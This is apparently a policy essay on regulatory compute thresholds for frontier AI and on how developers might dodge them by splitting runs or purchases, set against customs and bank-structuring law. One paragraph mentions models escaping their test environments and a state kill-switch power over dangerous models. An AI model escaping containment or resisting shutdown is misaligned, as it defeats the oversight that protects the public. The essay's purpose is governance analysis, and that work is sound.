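California may soon reduce the importance of its compute threshold. On 18 November 2026, the governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" includes developers below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, the proposal is the closest AI counterpart to abolishing the parcel exemption.

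The cost to small firms would depend on which duties the baseline includes. Publishing a contact address for reporting faults would cost almost nothing, but independent testing at every stage, which the recommendations also include, could cost a small company more than its training run. A state could apply a short list of duties to everyone and add others as developers grow, but it would still have to decide where to set the threshold for the expensive duties.

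Outside auditors would do much of the work for the state, as platforms and carriers did some of the checking for parcels. California recently passed one law creating a framework for independent organisations to verify AI safety and another setting up a registry of AI auditors.

The recommendations also include two powers that depend on a model's danger rather than its training compute. One would let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch. The other would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A shutdown order would cover a dangerous model whatever its compute, but it would work only if the developer controls every copy. It would need limits, such as a definition of an emergency,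 an expiry date and a quick appeal, because shutting down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it.

The recommendations followed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face. They may become law fairly quickly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

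A Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the recommendations gives more weight to making the existing law work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench bad policies but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

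The Carnegie report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the system for years. American customs law supports that view, since Congress raised the parcel limit several times but never changed the daily unit it chose in 1938. SB 53 is also hard to rely on for evidence about where its own threshold should be. The law produces reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it provides the least information about the exempt models that would show whether the threshold is too high.

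### Who the federal bills would cover

None of the three main frontier AI proposals from members of Congress has become law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the Commerce Department could have adjusted this threshold by rule. The bill therefore used California's threshold but let an agency change it, much as the European Commission can change the EU's.

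The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest to hire licensed auditors as well. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, followed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A developer outside a federal definition could therefore still have duties in California.

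The bills differ in when the government gets involved, which affects coverage as much as the compute figure does. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a developer could keep a powerful teacher model private and seek approval only for the student model it sells. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so the evaluators could examine the teacher too.

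The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest toward regulating companies. A federal centre could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, and a limit on it could cover experiments that are not counted in any model's total. This power gives officials wide discretion, because the right rate of growth is a matter of judgment. The draft would also delay most of its measures for 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 15 in that time.

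### Registers of large clusters and cloud customers

None of the repairs so far would reveal a training run that a developer kept secret. To detect one, officials need better data about hardware, as customs services needed better data about parcels.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, now revoked, required companies to report any computing cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. The machines had to be in one data centre and connected by a fast network. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days:

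10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

Ignoring any losses from spreading the run, ten centres with 10,000 chips each could do the same work in the same time without any of them reaching the limit. Because the order counted each data centre separately, it encouraged splitting in a way that the threshold for models did not.

A lower limit makes splitting harder but covers many more owners. The proposed treaty that Rahman studied would require owners to register if they have more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Many universities and medium-sized companies own that much and would have to register, keep records and perhaps admit inspectors, although almost none could train a frontier model.

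Efficiency gains also weaken plans that rely on monitoring clusters. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored.

To find developers who rent chips, a law could require cloud companies to verify each customer's identity and report anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute, much as the EU made sellers and importers responsible for parcel duty. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this for foreign customers in January 2024, and several papers on compute structuring recommend a broader one.

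Cloud companies' reports on their customers help against splitting only if somebody combines the reports. A regulator would need to know that customer A of one cloud company and customer B of another have the same owner, so each company would have to ask who controls its customers. This would burden small cloud companies and put clients' privacy at risk, since records of rented chips could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Requiring reports only on very large customers, and only to a public authority, would reduce both problems.

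### A chip allowance for each buyer

American export controls briefly included an exemption that added up each buyer's purchases. The AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted small quantities, measured as each final recipient's total over a calendar year.

The limit was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance". To get this figure for one chip, an exporter multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

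990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

26.9 million / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The unit resembles that of the American parcel exemption, which counted what one person imported in one day. But the parcel allowance reset daily, while the chip allowance reset each January, so a buyer gained nothing by dividing an order into monthly shipments. At most, a buyer could take 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

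The allowance was still large. At 40 percent of top speed, 1,700 H100s running for a year could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold:

1,700 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

A buyer who wanted the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have needed 19 recipients in one year. Setting up 19 companies costs very little compared with the chips. A limit per buyer therefore gives people a reason to create new buyers instead of splitting orders, and officials have to find out who controls each company. Exporters also have to learn what others have sold to the same recipient, the same problem American customs had with parcels from different carriers.

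The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody found out how well the system would have worked.

### The bank rule against splitting

One way banking law deals with splitting is to combine transactions. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add together transactions on the same business day if they know that these are by or for the same person. If a customer deposits $9,000 in the morning and $4,000 at another branch in the afternoon, the bank reports $13,000.

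The daily total misses a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. But a federal law makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report, with up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal and the bank added up the deposits correctly. This is much harsher than the customs rule on separate lots, under which the importer mainly lost the exemption.

A similar offence for compute would cover a customer who rented from ten cloud companies so that none of them would report the run. It would add less to the laws in the EU and California, where a developer already has to count the whole run toward the model's total. It could still make executives there more cautious than a fine of $1 million does, because they would risk prison themselves.

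Prosecutors would have to prove why the customer divided the work. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in 1994, in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks to pay down a $160,000 casino debt. Banks had to report cash purchases above $10,000. The Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that a person meant to avoid the report.

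An easier standard of proof catches more innocent people. For years, the Internal Revenue Service seized bank accounts because of a pattern of deposits just below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most cases in its sample involved legally earned money, often from small businesses. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money from an illegal source or money that the owner had divided to hide another crime.

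A developer may have innocent reasons to use several cloud companies, such as a shortage of chips at any one company, differences in price, or the risk that a breakdown at one site would stop the run. Lawmakers could protect such developers by letting them voluntarily report their total compute across all companies, since a developer that has disclosed all its contracts can hardly be trying to hide them.
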